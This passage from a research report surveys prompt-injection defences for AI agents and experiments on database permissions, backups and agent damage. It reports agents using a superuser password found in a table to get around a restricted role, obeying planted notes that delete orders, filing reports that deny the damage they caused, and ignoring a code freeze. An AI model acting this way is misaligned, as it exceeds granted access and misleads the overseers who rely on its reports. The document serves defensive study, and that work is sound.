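| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | CaMeL | 2.5%, against 17.5% without it | 27.5% |

CaMeL stopped more attacks than Progent in the direct comparison but completed only half as many ordinary tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* also suggests that CaMeL prevents agents from completing many ordinary tasks. The paper's percentages are all multiples of 2.5, so the test probably had 40 cases and CaMeL probably let one attack through. PromptArmor, which uses a model to filter out injected text, let through 7.5 percent of the attacks but completed 90 percent of the same tasks, so the difficulty of the tasks does not explain CaMeL's low completion rate.

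PromptArmor looks like the better choice on those figures, but filters can do worse when attackers adapt. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly rewrite injected text, using only reports of whether each attempt had worked. The PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28 percent of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Of the five defences that stopped all or nearly all of the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent remained effective against the rewritten ones.

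*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that Progent remained effective against adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around it. On average, 2.6 percent of these attacks succeeded, compared with 4.2 percent of standard attacks. The researchers based the adaptive attacks on one handwritten template, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

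### An injected refund to another account

Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to refund 30 euros on order 4127 for the broken lamp. The agent reads the delivery notes to check the damage. Someone has added an instruction there to send the refund to a different bank account.

With direct SQL access, the agent could follow the injected instruction by changing the account number stored with the order, if its role may update that column. The `refund_order` tool takes only an order number and an amount, and the shop's payment software returns the money to the card used for the purchase, so the agent can't use this tool to send the money anywhere else.

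The attacker can also ask for something the tool allows. The table compares several instructions, assuming that `refund_order` has the checks described earlier and that the order has no earlier refunds.

| Injected instruction | `refund_order` alone | With a check on the call or its values |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a different account | Impossible, no such parameter | Impossible |
| Refund a stranger's order | Rejected, order not assigned to this chat | Rejected |
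| Refund 90 euros | Rejected, above the 50-euro limit | Rejected |
| Refund 50 euros instead of 30 | Allowed | Blocked if the amount must match the employee's request |
| Refund 30 euros when the employee asked only for a summary | Allowed | Blocked, because the task includes no refund |
| Record the lamp as broken when it arrived intact | The 30-euro refund goes through | The 30-euro refund goes through |

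Ma and colleagues use the term "parameter injection" for an attack that calls a legitimate tool with the attacker's values. The 50-euro refund is an example. Progent can stop it with a rule that fixes the amount at 30, and CaMeL can stop it with a policy that rejects amounts taken from delivery notes. Zhang's single-use permissions can do something similar, because they can fix an action's arguments as well as the rows.

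These checks work only when the request is precise. If the employee writes "sort out the complaint on order 4127", the agent has to take the amount from the complaint or the notes, and no rule can check it against what the employee wanted. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and left the decision to the text the agent read. Employees may well prefer to write vague requests, since much of the reason to use an agent is to delegate the details.

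Rules about tools cannot catch the false report of a broken lamp, because the agent makes the call the employee asked for, with the right order and the right amount. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the privileges the agent's task needs. The shop can catch the lie only by checking it against a record that the attacker cannot write to, such as the warehouse's.

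Shi and colleagues also assume that the person giving the agent its task is honest. In a customer chat, that person is the customer, who may be the attacker. If Progent drafted its rules from her message, she could ask for a 50-euro refund and get a rule that allows it. So the shop should base the rules on its own records of what she bought and what it has already refunded.

### How common the attacks are

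Demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens. The planted advert worked against the job marketplace in every run, but Pedro and colleagues built the marketplace themselves and chose its database login. The success rates in the 2026 study of data agents likewise come from attacks that researchers wrote and databases they prepared. Kaya and colleagues' experiment found that agents often obeyed a planted note, but it can't show how many real databases contain one.

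Evidence from real use is limited. Supabase said that no customer had reported a leak, but it has an interest in saying so, and a customer might not notice one extra message on a ticket. The flawed PostgreSQL server's 21,000 weekly downloads include any automated installations and test projects, so they do not show how many production databases were exposed.

Results also go out of date quickly. In *The Devil is in the Context*, none of the selected older attacks worked on a recent model, even without a defence, but 17.5 percent of the new ones did. AgentDojo's agents send messages and make payments through predefined tools instead of writing SQL, so its results are better evidence about a tool like `refund_order` than about an agent with direct SQL access.

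## A controlled experiment on permissions, backups and damage

Kaya and colleagues designed their November 2026 study to show how changing one safeguard alters the outcome of the same mistake. In the first stage, a script made the same 22 mistakes on four database engines. No model was involved, so any difference in damage came from the engine or its settings. In the second stage, small language models carried out tasks on nine engines in 9,468 trials. These trials showed which mistakes agents make on their own.

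### Marker rows, recovery drills and permission settings

In the study's invented shop, every 50th record in each production data set was a marker row with a legal-hold flag. A marker row counted as lost if it was missing or had changed in a way the task did not call for. A program compared the database before and after each trial, so the score did not depend on the agent's account of its work.

The study's main measure was permanent loss. After each scripted mistake, the program ran a recovery drill using whatever undo or backup the engine had available, then counted the marker rows still lost.

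Marker rows make up about 2 percent of the data, so the measure misses small deletions. In one task, five orders with negative totals broke a nightly report, and the user asked the agent to fix the report. In 19 of 612 trials, the agent deleted production orders but no marker rows.

The scripted stage compared five permission settings:

- the default login from the vendor's quickstart instructions, usually a superuser
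- a restricted role built from the vendor's least-privilege documentation, which can read, add, change and delete rows but cannot change the structure of tables
- the default login behind a simple denylist of keywords
- the default login behind a stronger denylist, which normalises each statement and then checks it against more patterns
- the restricted role behind the stronger denylist

Each setting ran once with no recovery prepared and once with the minimum backup the vendor documents. With 22 mistakes and four engines, that makes 880 combinations. SQLite has no user accounts and so no restricted role, which removes 88 combinations and leaves 792.

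### What stopped the scripted mistakes

With the default login and no backup, 20 of the 21 mistakes that applied to at least two of the four engines (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite) ended the same way on every engine they applied to. The exception was the rolled-back table drop, which PostgreSQL and SQLite undid but MySQL and MariaDB did not. Kaya and colleagues had predicted that at least 30 percent of the mistakes would end differently across engines, but none of these engines has a built-in way to undo a mistake after it commits.

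The safeguards made a much bigger difference. The table covers the 53 cases, excluding SQLite, in which a mistake permanently destroyed marker rows under the default login. A case is one mistake on one engine.

| Mistake | Cases | Stopped by restricted role | Stopped by stronger denylist | Stopped by both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table or similar object | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
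| Updating many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Dropping data with a found administrator login | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Running a staging cleanup on production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wording a statement to get past the denylist | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropping a table in a transaction, then rolling back | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The restricted role blocked every table drop because it has no permission for DDL. It blocked none of the mass updates because the UPDATE privilege doesn't limit how many orders a statement can change. Three of the four kinds of mass deletion also succeeded, since the role has the DELETE privilege. The kind it blocked was presumably TRUNCATE, which the role has no permission to run.

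The stronger denylist stopped all six mass updates, while the simple one stopped none. The stronger denylist's result is weak evidence, because the mistakes were updates without a WHERE clause and one of its rules blocks exactly that. The same people wrote the rule and the mistakes in the same week. Both denylists can be bypassed, and the statements written to bypass them succeeded on all three engines.

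The denylist also offers less protection against the found administrator login than its success suggests. It blocked the word DROP regardless of who was logged in, and it could not detect that the login was stolen. A statement that matched none of its patterns would have run with a superuser's permissions.

Together, the role and the stronger denylist stopped 41 of the 53 cases. This share can't be used to estimate how much protection a company would get, because nobody knows how often each mistake happens in practice. Of the 12 remaining cases, six were mass deletions, three were bypasses, and three were staging cleanups that ran on production. The engine allowed those cleanups because the restricted role could write to both staging and production. A separate login for staging, with no rights in production, would have stopped them.

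### Documented backups under easy conditions

Without a backup, marker rows were permanently lost after 17 of 21 mistakes on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on both MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 of 17 on SQLite. With the vendors' minimum backup, none were permanently lost on any of the four databases. Waiting ten minutes before the drill made no difference.

Recovery was easy in these trials, however, because the program made each backup just after filling the database and nobody placed an order between the backup and the mistake. The result confirms that the documented steps work, but a busy shop could lose more. On SQLite, for example, the backup was a copy of the database file, so restoring it would erase every order placed since the copy. The figures without a backup are probably too pessimistic for MySQL, which keeps a log of changes by default. The program cleared this log before each trial, and a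 server with a complete log might recover more.

One mistake created a new superuser. On MySQL and MariaDB, this account remained after the restore because the backup contained the application's databases but not the server's accounts. PostgreSQL's backup covered the whole server, so restoring it removed the account. A company that backs up only its application's databases on MySQL or MariaDB should also check the list of users after an incident.

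### Small models on nine engines

For the second stage, Kaya and colleagues gave each agent three tools: one to run a statement, one to list tables and similar objects, and one to file a final report. The agent had at most 15 turns and could not run commands on the machine. Most runs used one of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Granite-4.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B or Gemma-4-12B. These models have 8 to 12 billion parameters and are small enough to run on a laptop.

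Four of the 12 core tasks were harmless, such as marking an order as shipped. The other eight had a hazard that the prompt did not mention. In one, the user said the disk was 95 percent full and asked the agent to free space by clearing whatever was taking up the most room. Each model did each task in three wordings, three times per wording, for a total of 432 trials for each engine and permission setting. The agents had either the default login or the restricted role, with no prepared backup and no denylist.

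The production database contained a backup copy of the orders table, with its own marker rows. Under the default login, 392 trials ended in permanent loss, and in more than half of them (215), the only missing marker rows were in this copy. Most of these 215 trials came from the task whose list of tables to keep omitted the copy. Kaya and colleagues therefore added a count of trials that lost original rows.

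| Engine | Any marker rows lost, default login | Any marker rows lost, restricted role | Original rows lost, default login | Original rows lost, restricted role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
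| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | No roles | 6.2% | No roles |

On PostgreSQL, the restricted role mainly protected the backup copy. Counting every marker row, the number of trials with losses fell from 59 to 22, but 21 trials lost original rows under each setting. Protecting the copy helps, but the shop could do that just as well by storing it where the agent can't reach it.

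Another 2,916 trials on MariaDB, Redis and Elasticsearch gave results close to those of their nearest relatives, MySQL, Valkey and OpenSearch.

### Why the role helped on Valkey but not on PostgreSQL

In Valkey, FLUSHDB empties one numbered database and FLUSHALL empties all of them. Of the 48 trials that lost original rows under the default login, 42 were wipes during two tasks that asked the agent to clean up or reset staging. The restricted identity could still delete individual keys but could not use either command, and the losses stopped.

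On PostgreSQL, the harmful command was usually DELETE, which the restricted role allows. Under each setting, 21 trials lost original rows, and 11 of those came from the planted support note about cancelled orders. Nearly all the others came from the task about disk space, where some agents with the restricted role turned to DELETE after the engine blocked them from dropping or truncating a table.

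The restricted role is only loosely least privilege, because the vendors' recipes cover what applications may generally need, including deleting rows. A read-only role for summarising notes, or the shop's own refund role, would have blocked the deletion requested in the note. Kaya and colleagues did not test such narrow roles, row-level security or constrained write operations, so their PostgreSQL result is evidence against the vendors' general-purpose role, not against least privilege.

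The loss rate for Valkey under the default login is probably too high. Production data was in database 0, where every Valkey connection starts. In 23 trials, the agent tried to empty staging but ran FLUSHDB without switching to database 1, which emptied production. On the SQL engines, the same mistake would have failed because the session did not start inside the production data. Without those 23 trials, the loss rate would be about 6 percent. Another 15 trials used FLUSHALL, which would have wiped production in any layout.

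The other engines show how much depends on the way a vendor divides up permissions:

- Kafka, which stores streams of records in "topics", uses one permission for deleting records and deleting topics. Withholding it blocked the operations behind 12 of the 14 trials that lost original rows. In the other two, the agent wrote a newer record over a marker, which the restricted identity may also do, so the zero is partly luck. Kafka documents no ready-made role for an application, so the researchers put this one together themselves.
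- MongoDB has a built-in role called `readWrite` that can also drop whole collections, its equivalent of tables. A developer who wants to prevent this has to define a custom role.
- OpenSearch lets an identity that may edit documents change many of them at once. Under the restricted role, the agents that obeyed the planted note did not remove the cancelled orders but overwrote their status or other fields, which still damaged the marker rows.

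The restricted role had little effect on ordinary work on the databases where the researchers could measure a difference. On PostgreSQL, agents completed 94 percent of the harmless tasks under either setting. The largest drop was on Cassandra, from 78 to 69 percent. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, agents completed only 8 to 26 percent even with the default login, mostly because they could not write valid commands, so any further drop from the restricted role would not have shown up.

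On Valkey, the agents were bad at the command language but still permanently lost marker rows in 19 percent of the hazardous tasks, about as often as on PostgreSQL. An agent can wipe a Valkey database with the one-word command FLUSHDB, but to change a single order correctly it has to know how the shop stores orders.

### Undo defaults on Cassandra and ClickHouse

Despite Cassandra's zero, agents with the default login lost marker rows there in 62 of 432 trials. The recovery drill restored all of those rows. By default, Cassandra takes a snapshot before it truncates or drops a table.

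Permissions helped much less on Cassandra. Its MODIFY permission covers INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and TRUNCATE together, so an administrator cannot allow ordinary writes and forbid TRUNCATE. Across both settings, agents lost marker rows in 83 trials, but only one loss was permanent. It came from an UPDATE. Cassandra takes a snapshot before a TRUNCATE but not before an UPDATE or DELETE, so snapshots would not help if an agent preferred DELETE to TRUNCATE.

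ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default, during which the UNDROP command can restore it. Before any recovery, ClickHouse had losses in 68 of 432 trials, the highest rate of the nine engines. After the recovery drill, 17 losses remained, most of them from deletions and other changes that UNDROP does not cover. The drill ran within seconds of the mistake, but someone who noticed a dropped table after ten minutes would have been too late to restore it with UNDROP.

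These two results come from recovery drills that Kaya and colleagues ran after seeing the experiment's first results, because the recovery step built into the live trials did nothing. They reset each engine, replayed the agent's successful statements and then ran the drill. The replay reproduced the recorded damage in 193 of 194 trials, so the method seems sound, but the researchers chose it when they already knew how much each engine had lost.

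### A password in an application table

A settings table in the shop's production data contained a superuser's name and password. Agents saw the password in 106 of the 4,032 trials with the restricted role and used it in 24 of those. Qwen3.5-9B saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20, while Gemma-4-12B saw it in 34 and used it in 4. The other two models saw it in two trials in total and never used it.

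Eighteen of the 24 uses came in a task that asked for a new required field on the orders table. The restricted role cannot change a table's structure, so the engine rejected the change. The agent then looked through the production tables, found the password and made the change as a superuser. The user got what they asked for, which makes this behaviour easy to miss. Two other uses ended in permanent loss. On MongoDB an agent dropped a whole database, and on OpenSearch an agent deleted the backup copy of the orders.

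Kaya and colleagues had built a separate task to test for this, and it happened in none of the 288 trials. No agent saw the password in that task, so the result doesn't show whether agents would refrain from using it. In 127 of those trials, the agent guessed at other identities, such as `admin` or `root`, and the engines rejected every attempt. The 24 in 106 comes from a count added later and depends heavily on one model and one task, but it does show that some agents get around a narrow role this way.

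### Planted notes and a code freeze

Agents obeyed the planted note in 13 percent of all trials. The rate is low mostly because many agents never read the note. On PostgreSQL, 51 of 72 agents reached it and 22 obeyed. On Valkey one agent reached it, and on Kafka none did. A more capable model would presumably find the note more often, so the low rates on Valkey and Kafka don't show that those engines are safe.

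Obedience was also hard to count. The scoring program looked for missing orders and found that 3 of the 18 agents that read the note on OpenSearch had obeyed it. A later check of the records found 8 more that had marked the orders as deleted, for a total of 11.

In another task, set during a code freeze, the user asked how many orders had been cancelled and told the agent not to change anything. None of the 612 trials produced a write. However, the task gave the agent no reason to write, whereas Lemkin's Replit agent was in the middle of building an app when it ignored a freeze.

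### Missing and mistaken reports

The study also measured how well agents describe the damage they cause. Agents using the four main models caused some damage in 739 trials. In 123 of those trials, the agent filed no report, almost always because it had used up its 15 turns. An agent with a higher turn limit might do better.

Of the 616 reports that agents filed, the scoring program flagged 49 as omitting or denying the damage. Kaya and colleagues read these and found that 23 were accurate, which leaves 26 bad reports, or about 4 percent of those filed. Counting the trials with no report, about one in five damaging trials ended without a usable account. The true share may be higher, because nobody reread the reports that the program had passed.

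Many of the bad reports involved Valkey. The agents wrote that they had emptied database 1, which held staging, when they had emptied database 0. One agent added that production was not affected. These agents had probably described what they meant to do instead of checking what they had done. A company that relied on such a report would restore the wrong database, so it should compare the data with an earlier copy to decide what to restore.

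### How strong the evidence is

The 9,468 trials provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. When the same model repeated the same task, the result for permanent loss was the same at least 94 percent of the time. The three wordings of each task also gave very similar results. Each engine therefore has only about a dozen independent tasks, and when the results are analyzed by task, no difference between the default login and the restricted role is statistically significant, even on Valkey. The Valkey result is believable mainly because its cause is known.

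Kaya and colleagues registered their predictions and main measure in advance, but they added the count of original rows in late October, after seeing the results. On the registered measure, the restricted role reduced losses on six of eight engines, while the count of original rows shows a clear benefit only on Valkey and Kafka. The later measure is closer to what a business fears losing, and its results are easy to explain from the logged statements. But because it was chosen after the fact, somebody should test it again on new tasks.

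Four of the seven registered predictions failed, and the three that succeeded are weaker evidence than they appear. The first successful prediction was that the restricted role would beat the stronger denylist on at least one kind of mistake. It did so only for changes to a table's structure, which the role forbids by definition. The second, that documented backups would reduce permanent loss, succeeded under the easy conditions already described. The third was that attempts to do damage would vary more between engines than between models. Its measure counted deletions and updates that the user had requested, but missed some harmful commands on Valkey and OpenSearch. With those commands included, the result for the hazardous tasks was inconclusive.

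The choice of model affected the rate of permanent loss about as much as the choice of engine did. With the default login, the rate ranged from 3.0 percent for Granite-4.1-8B to 16.8 percent for Gemma-4-12B.

The researchers develop LibreDB Studio, a free database tool, and their team sells a related product. They did not test their own agent, and they disclosed in advance that one possible outcome would favour their product's approach to read-only access. They used an AI coding assistant to write much of the software, including the scoring program. They do not report the human audit they had planned, so no independent person has checked the scoring.

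The study's code and the record of every trial are public. The researchers sent a draft to every database vendor and model provider in the study and gave them 21 days to respond. No one who replied reported a factual error, but none of the replies was an official statement, so this is only a weak endorsement. Nobody appears to have replicated the study yet.

### Frontier models

The most important open question is whether leading commercial models would do the same damage. Kaya and colleagues ran the core tasks once per wording on a 4-billion-parameter model and a 35-billion-parameter one. With the default login, permanent loss was 12.0 percent for the smaller model and 12.7 percent for the larger, compared with 10.8 percent for Qwen3.5-9B on the same runs. The largest model was much better at ordinary tasks on MongoDB and Valkey but lost no less data. But it uses only about 3 billion parameters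 at a time, so this comparison covers a narrow range.

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents and scored them by the state in which they left a project. Kaya and colleagues report that every model in that benchmark took harmful actions more than 54 percent of the time, and that the rate changed little between 9 and 397 billion parameters. This suggests that increasing model size alone does not prevent harmful actions, although damage to a software project differs from damage to a live database.

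*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of frontier models on databases. It gives agents 106 faults to diagnose and repair on a running PostgreSQL database, with one run per fault, and deducts points for unsafe actions. The agents have to find the cause among thousands of measurements and business logs, and a fault may have several acceptable repairs with different drawbacks. This is much closer to a database administrator's job than the invented shop is. But it uses a single database engine. It also doesn't compare a restricted role with a denylist or include recovery drills, so it can show whether a frontier model acts unsafely during a repair but not which safeguard would have limited the damage.

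Frontier models also fail at many repairs. In *DiagDBench* (2026), another benchmark for diagnosing and fixing databases, the best of eight agents ran on GPT-6 Astra and scored 56.24 out of 100. A company therefore can't drop the restricted role and the backup on the assumption that a frontier model will fix a database correctly. The score doesn't measure how often agents cause damage, since a failed repair may do no harm.

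## Experiments on whether agents write correct changes

A company usually notices a deleted table within hours, but a refund on the wrong order can go unnoticed for months because the agent had permission to make it and no constraint rejected it. Kaya and colleagues counted destroyed rows, while other researchers have tested whether agents follow the rules for changes they are allowed to make.

### Six rules missing from the schema

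A CHECK constraint covers one row, and a uniqueness rule covers one table. Companies usually enforce broader rules in their application's code, which an agent with direct SQL access bypasses. The SQL standard has included CREATE ASSERTION, a statement for general rules, since 1992. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) say they know of only one major database that supports it, Oracle 26ai, whose support has significant limits.

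They tested how language models handle such rules, using the schema of a university database that did not declare these six:

- No two people may share an ID, although the database spreads people over three tables.
- No two people may share an email address.
- Two similar rules cover the IDs and names of posts, texts and videos.
- An instructor may advise at most five students.
- Everyone with the same role must have the same access profile.

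For each of the six rules, Kalumin and Deshpande wrote one request for an insert or update. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra each wrote the SQL for every request five times, which makes 60 trials. The researchers then repeated all 60 with the rules in the prompt.

| What the SQL did | Rules not stated | Rules stated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote without any check | 60 | 4 |
| Skipped an invalid write without an error | 0 | 40 |
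| Checked first and raised an error | 0 | 15 |
| Nothing, because the response was empty | 0 | 1 |

The results in the first column are not very surprising, since a developer who saw only the schema might also have written a plain INSERT. But a company that gives an agent a schema and a login puts it in the same position, and some of the rules, such as unique IDs, are easy to guess.

With the rules stated, the most common response put a condition around the write. For the limit of five students, it might look like this:

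```sql
INSERT INTO student (student_id, name, advisor_id)
SELECT 880, 'Ana Ruiz', 12
 WHERE (SELECT count(*) FROM student WHERE advisor_id = 12) < 5;
```

If instructor 12 already has five students, this statement inserts no rows and raises no error. As with row-level security, an agent that overlooks the row count may report success.

Stating the rules also made the SQL much longer. For the rule about people's IDs, the average length rose from 16 words to 153. In several trials, the SQL contained placeholders that the model did not mention, and running it would have stored them as data.

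Kalumin and Deshpande read the SQL but did not run it, so their counts show which checks were missing, not how much bad data would result. The study used only six requests, so the counts are also only a rough guide to how often models omit a check elsewhere.

### How a limit of five lets in six

A correct check can still fail when two agents write at once. Under PostgreSQL's default setting, READ COMMITTED, a statement sees other transactions' changes only if they committed before it started. Suppose instructor 12 has four students, and two agents each add one:

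| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Students committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts 4 | | 4 |
| 2 | | Counts 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Inserts a student | | 4 |
| 4 | | Inserts a student | 4 |
| 5 | Commits | | 5 |
| 6 | | Commits | 6 |

Both agents checked the limit and found room for one more student. Database researchers call this write skew, in which two transactions check the same condition and then write different rows, so neither write blocks the other. The INSERT for Ana has the same weakness even though it counts and writes in one statement, because its count also misses other transactions' uncommitted rows.

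Ordinary code usually leaves a few milliseconds between the check and the write. An agent that counts rows in one tool call and inserts in the next may leave several seconds while the model generates the second call, giving other writers much more time to change the data.

### Closing the gap

PostgreSQL's strictest transaction isolation setting, SERIALIZABLE, prevents the sixth student from being added. If two transactions could not have produced their combined result by running one after the other, PostgreSQL cancels one of them with an error. The program must then rerun the whole cancelled transaction, including the count, which is now five. Every transaction that affects the limit must use SERIALIZABLE for this to work. Only one of the 60 responses written with the rules in view used this method.

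A lock can make the second agent wait:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT 1 FROM instructor WHERE instructor_id = 12 FOR UPDATE;
SELECT count(*) FROM student WHERE advisor_id = 12;
-- insert the student only if the count is below 5
COMMIT;
```

The second agent waits at the SELECT ... FOR UPDATE until the first has committed, then counts five. This protects the limit only if every writer follows the same steps. In Kalumin and Deshpande's trials, some responses to a request locked the instructor's row, but another was a plain UPDATE with no check. Locking a whole table blocks every other writer, including legitimate ones. One response locked seven of the database's eight tables to insert a single row.

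It is safer to put the limit in the database, where it applies whatever SQL the model writes. The developer can store the count on the instructor's row, so that an ordinary CHECK covers it:

```sql
ALTER TABLE instructor ADD COLUMN advisees int NOT NULL DEFAULT 0
  CHECK (advisees <= 5);
```

The developer fills in the current counts and adds a trigger that updates them whenever a student gains, changes or loses an adviser. Both agents' inserts then update the same row. The second insert waits for the first, then fails the CHECK because it would raise the count from five to six, and the database cancels it. This works even for a plain INSERT like those in the first 60 trials. A trigger that only counted the students would have the same race condition as before. The agent's role must also lack permission to change the counter directly or remove the trigger.

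The shop's running refund total works the same way. If two chats each try to refund 40 euros on a 60-euro order, both have to update that order's total, and the second fails.

### Constraint indexes and their cost

Extra counters and triggers slow down writes. Kalumin and Deshpande therefore built constraint indexes, a PostgreSQL extension that uses shared memory to store the facts needed to check a rule. For the adviser limit, it stores the number of students per instructor. A write first locks the values it affects, then checks and updates the index, then changes the table. If the transaction fails, the extension reverses its changes to the index.

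The table gives transactions per second with 256 clients writing at once. The "extra tables" column shows the faster of two conventional methods that store the facts in additional tables and stay correct when clients write simultaneously.

| Workload | No enforcement | Extra tables | Constraint index | Speed kept with index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a student's adviser, limit of five | 49,200 | 25,200 | 38,700 | 79% |
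| Insert a person, unique ID and email | 87,700 | 57,800 | 79,600 | 91% |
| Link a person to course content, limits on both | 91,900 | 36,600 | 88,100 | 96% |
| Mixed operations under several rules | 52,600 | 37,100 | 44,400 | 84% |

Enforcing the adviser limit through extra tables reduced the maximum speed by about half, while the constraint index reduced it by about a fifth. A shop that issues a few refunds a minute would not notice either slowdown, so a counter with a CHECK is probably good enough. The researchers did not measure how much SERIALIZABLE or explicit locks reduce speed, so it is unclear from these figures whether an index would be faster.

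The prototype checks only writes that call its own functions, so it does not yet protect against the agents that motivated it, which can bypass it with a plain INSERT. A company could use it inside a constrained write operation, but not where agents have direct SQL access. Kalumin and Deshpande also wrote the code for each rule by hand.

They recommend that a rejected write return the rule it broke and the conflicting values, so that the agent can correct its request. This would help an agent that accidentally reuses an ID, but not one that assigns Ana to the wrong instructor.

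### Stray writes during read-only tasks

A written rule may also stop an agent from writing to the database when its task doesn't require it. In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, Ye (2026) gave four models 401 questions about a payments database under each of four set-ups, for a total of 6,416 runs. In two set-ups, the agent had a tool that accepted any SQL. In the other two, the prompt listed the permitted tables and the forbidden operations, and the tool checked every statement against that list.

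Without the rules, agents submitted 166 statements that would change the database, in 26 runs (fewer than 1 in 100). GLM-5.3-Flash submitted 119 of these statements, all in runs where it tried to create temporary tables. GPT-5.6 submitted none under any set-up, and no model submitted any with the rules.

Two of the runs without rules changed the database. In one, DeepSeek created a temporary table, which disappeared because the tool opened a new connection for every call. The agent worked out the cause and created permanent tables instead. In the other, Claude Sonnet 5 created permanent tables from the start. Both agents then answered the question incorrectly. Ye suggests that keeping one connection open would probably have prevented both changes.

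This is encouraging but limited evidence for written rules. In the set-ups with rules, the agent also had different tools and was told to look up definitions before writing SQL, so the rules may not fully explain the result. The check that backed up the rules never had to block a write, so the experiment did not test it against an agent that ignored the prompt. None of the questions needed a write, so the result doesn't show whether an agent told to issue refunds would issue the right ones.

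### Business rules that agents read but do not apply

Ye's experiment also shows how an agent can misread valid data. In the payments database, an empty field in a fee rule means that the rule applies to every value of that field. When one agent was asked for the average fee on a 50-euro credit transaction, it left out the fee rules with an empty field and answered 0.353053 euros instead of 0.352294, even though the manual in its prompt explained the empty fields. An agent asked to store that fee would have saved the wrong number, and no permission or type check would have caught the error.

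Agents applied the rules much more reliably when they could look up one definition at a time than when the prompt contained the whole manual. On tasks that required six particular conditions, agents with the whole manual included all six in 3 to 9 percent of runs, depending on the model, while agents with lookups did so in 39 to 98 percent. Even with lookups, the best model answered only 77 percent of the hard questions correctly. A company whose agent writes calculated values should therefore put the formula in the operation itself.

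### Permissions described to the model

In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respect a role's permissions when writing SQL. They added invented roles to 53 databases from three existing benchmarks, and human reviewers checked that the roles were plausible. The model received a question, the schema and a list of what the role could do with each column. It had to write SQL that the role permitted or refuse.

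In the table, a violation means that the model either answered a request it should have refused or wrote SQL that exceeded the role's permissions. The last column covers only requests the role was allowed to make.

| Model | Violations, Spider | Violations, BIRD | Violations, LiveSQLBench | Correct and permitted SQL, LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% | 28.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% | 18.4% |
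| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% | 16.2% |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% | 10.9% |

Of the three, only LiveSQLBench includes data changes, and these figures combine them with reads. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. If a company has configured its grants properly, the database would reject most attempts to exceed a role's permissions. The last column is more worrying, because the database would run a permitted statement even if it was wrong. GPT-5 did about as badly without any roles, at 27.2 percent, so task difficulty explains more of its failures than the permissions do.

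In one example, the request was to mark overdue audits as `Overdue`. The role was not allowed to make this change, so Snowflake-R1-7B should have refused. Its reasoning included the need for an UPDATE, but its final answer was a SELECT that listed the audits. A user who expected an update could mistake the list for confirmation of the change.

Hiding forbidden columns from the model reduced violations on BIRD for four of the five models tested, but GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 12.7 to 26.8 percent. Instead of refusing, models often answered from the columns they could see. With writes, the same behavior could put wrong data in the database. An agent that can't see the refund column might record the refund in a notes column, and the database would accept it.

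Training Llama3-SQLCoder-8B on examples with roles cut its violations on Spider from 50 to 6 percent, but the model then produced correct SQL for fewer permitted requests and refused many of them.

### Separate SQL tools for each privilege

*BridgeScope*, by Weng, Liu and colleagues, builds permissions into the agent's tools. It replaces a single tool for arbitrary SQL with separate ones for SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE and other actions. An agent gets the UPDATE tool only if its user may update at least one table or other object. Before running a statement, the tool checks the user's rights to the objects the statement refers to, along with any extra restrictions the user has set. A manager who is allowed to drop tables can therefore stop her agent from dropping them.

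BridgeScope also labels each table in the schema with the user's permissions, so the model can see that a table exists but is off limits. This may avoid some of the guessing that Fei and colleagues saw when they hid columns, although nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

Two other features affect correctness. One tool looks up the values in a column. This helps the model write `category = 'women'` instead of `category = 'women''s wear'`, which matches nothing. Other tools begin, commit and roll back transactions. In an example from Weng and colleagues, an agent for a chain store inserts the day's sales and refunds in one transaction, so a failure cannot leave only one of them recorded. The model still has to begin the transaction itself.

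Researchers tested BridgeScope on a version of BIRD extended with tasks that change data. Stopping impossible or unauthorised tasks early helped cut the number of tokens, the units of text the model processes, by up to 80 percent. This figure does not measure whether the writes were correct. The UPDATE tool still runs SQL that the model writes, so it has the same limits as SQL run under a narrow role.

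### Policy breaches with predefined tools

Customer-service benchmarks test agents that don't write SQL. In τ²-bench, the agent has a written company policy and a set of tools, some of which read data and some of which change it. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes its airline, retail and telecom tests as including tasks where the agent must make a change and tasks where it must refuse. The score depends partly on the final state of the database, so a wrong change counts against the agent even if its reply is polite.

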